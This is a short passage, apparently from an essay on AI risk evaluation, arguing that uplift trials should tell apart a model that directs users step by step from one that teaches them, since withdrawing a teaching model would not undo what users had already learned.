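The bearer claim matters again once a model has crossed a threshold and someone has to decide how to respond. Two models could produce the same uplift during a trial, one by directing every step and the other by teaching. A few sessions without the model at the end of the trial would distinguish them. Withdrawing the first model would stop most of its users, but withdrawing the second wouldn't stop anyone who had finished learning. Designing a model to teach students better could therefore make its effects harder to reverse in a dangerous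 field.
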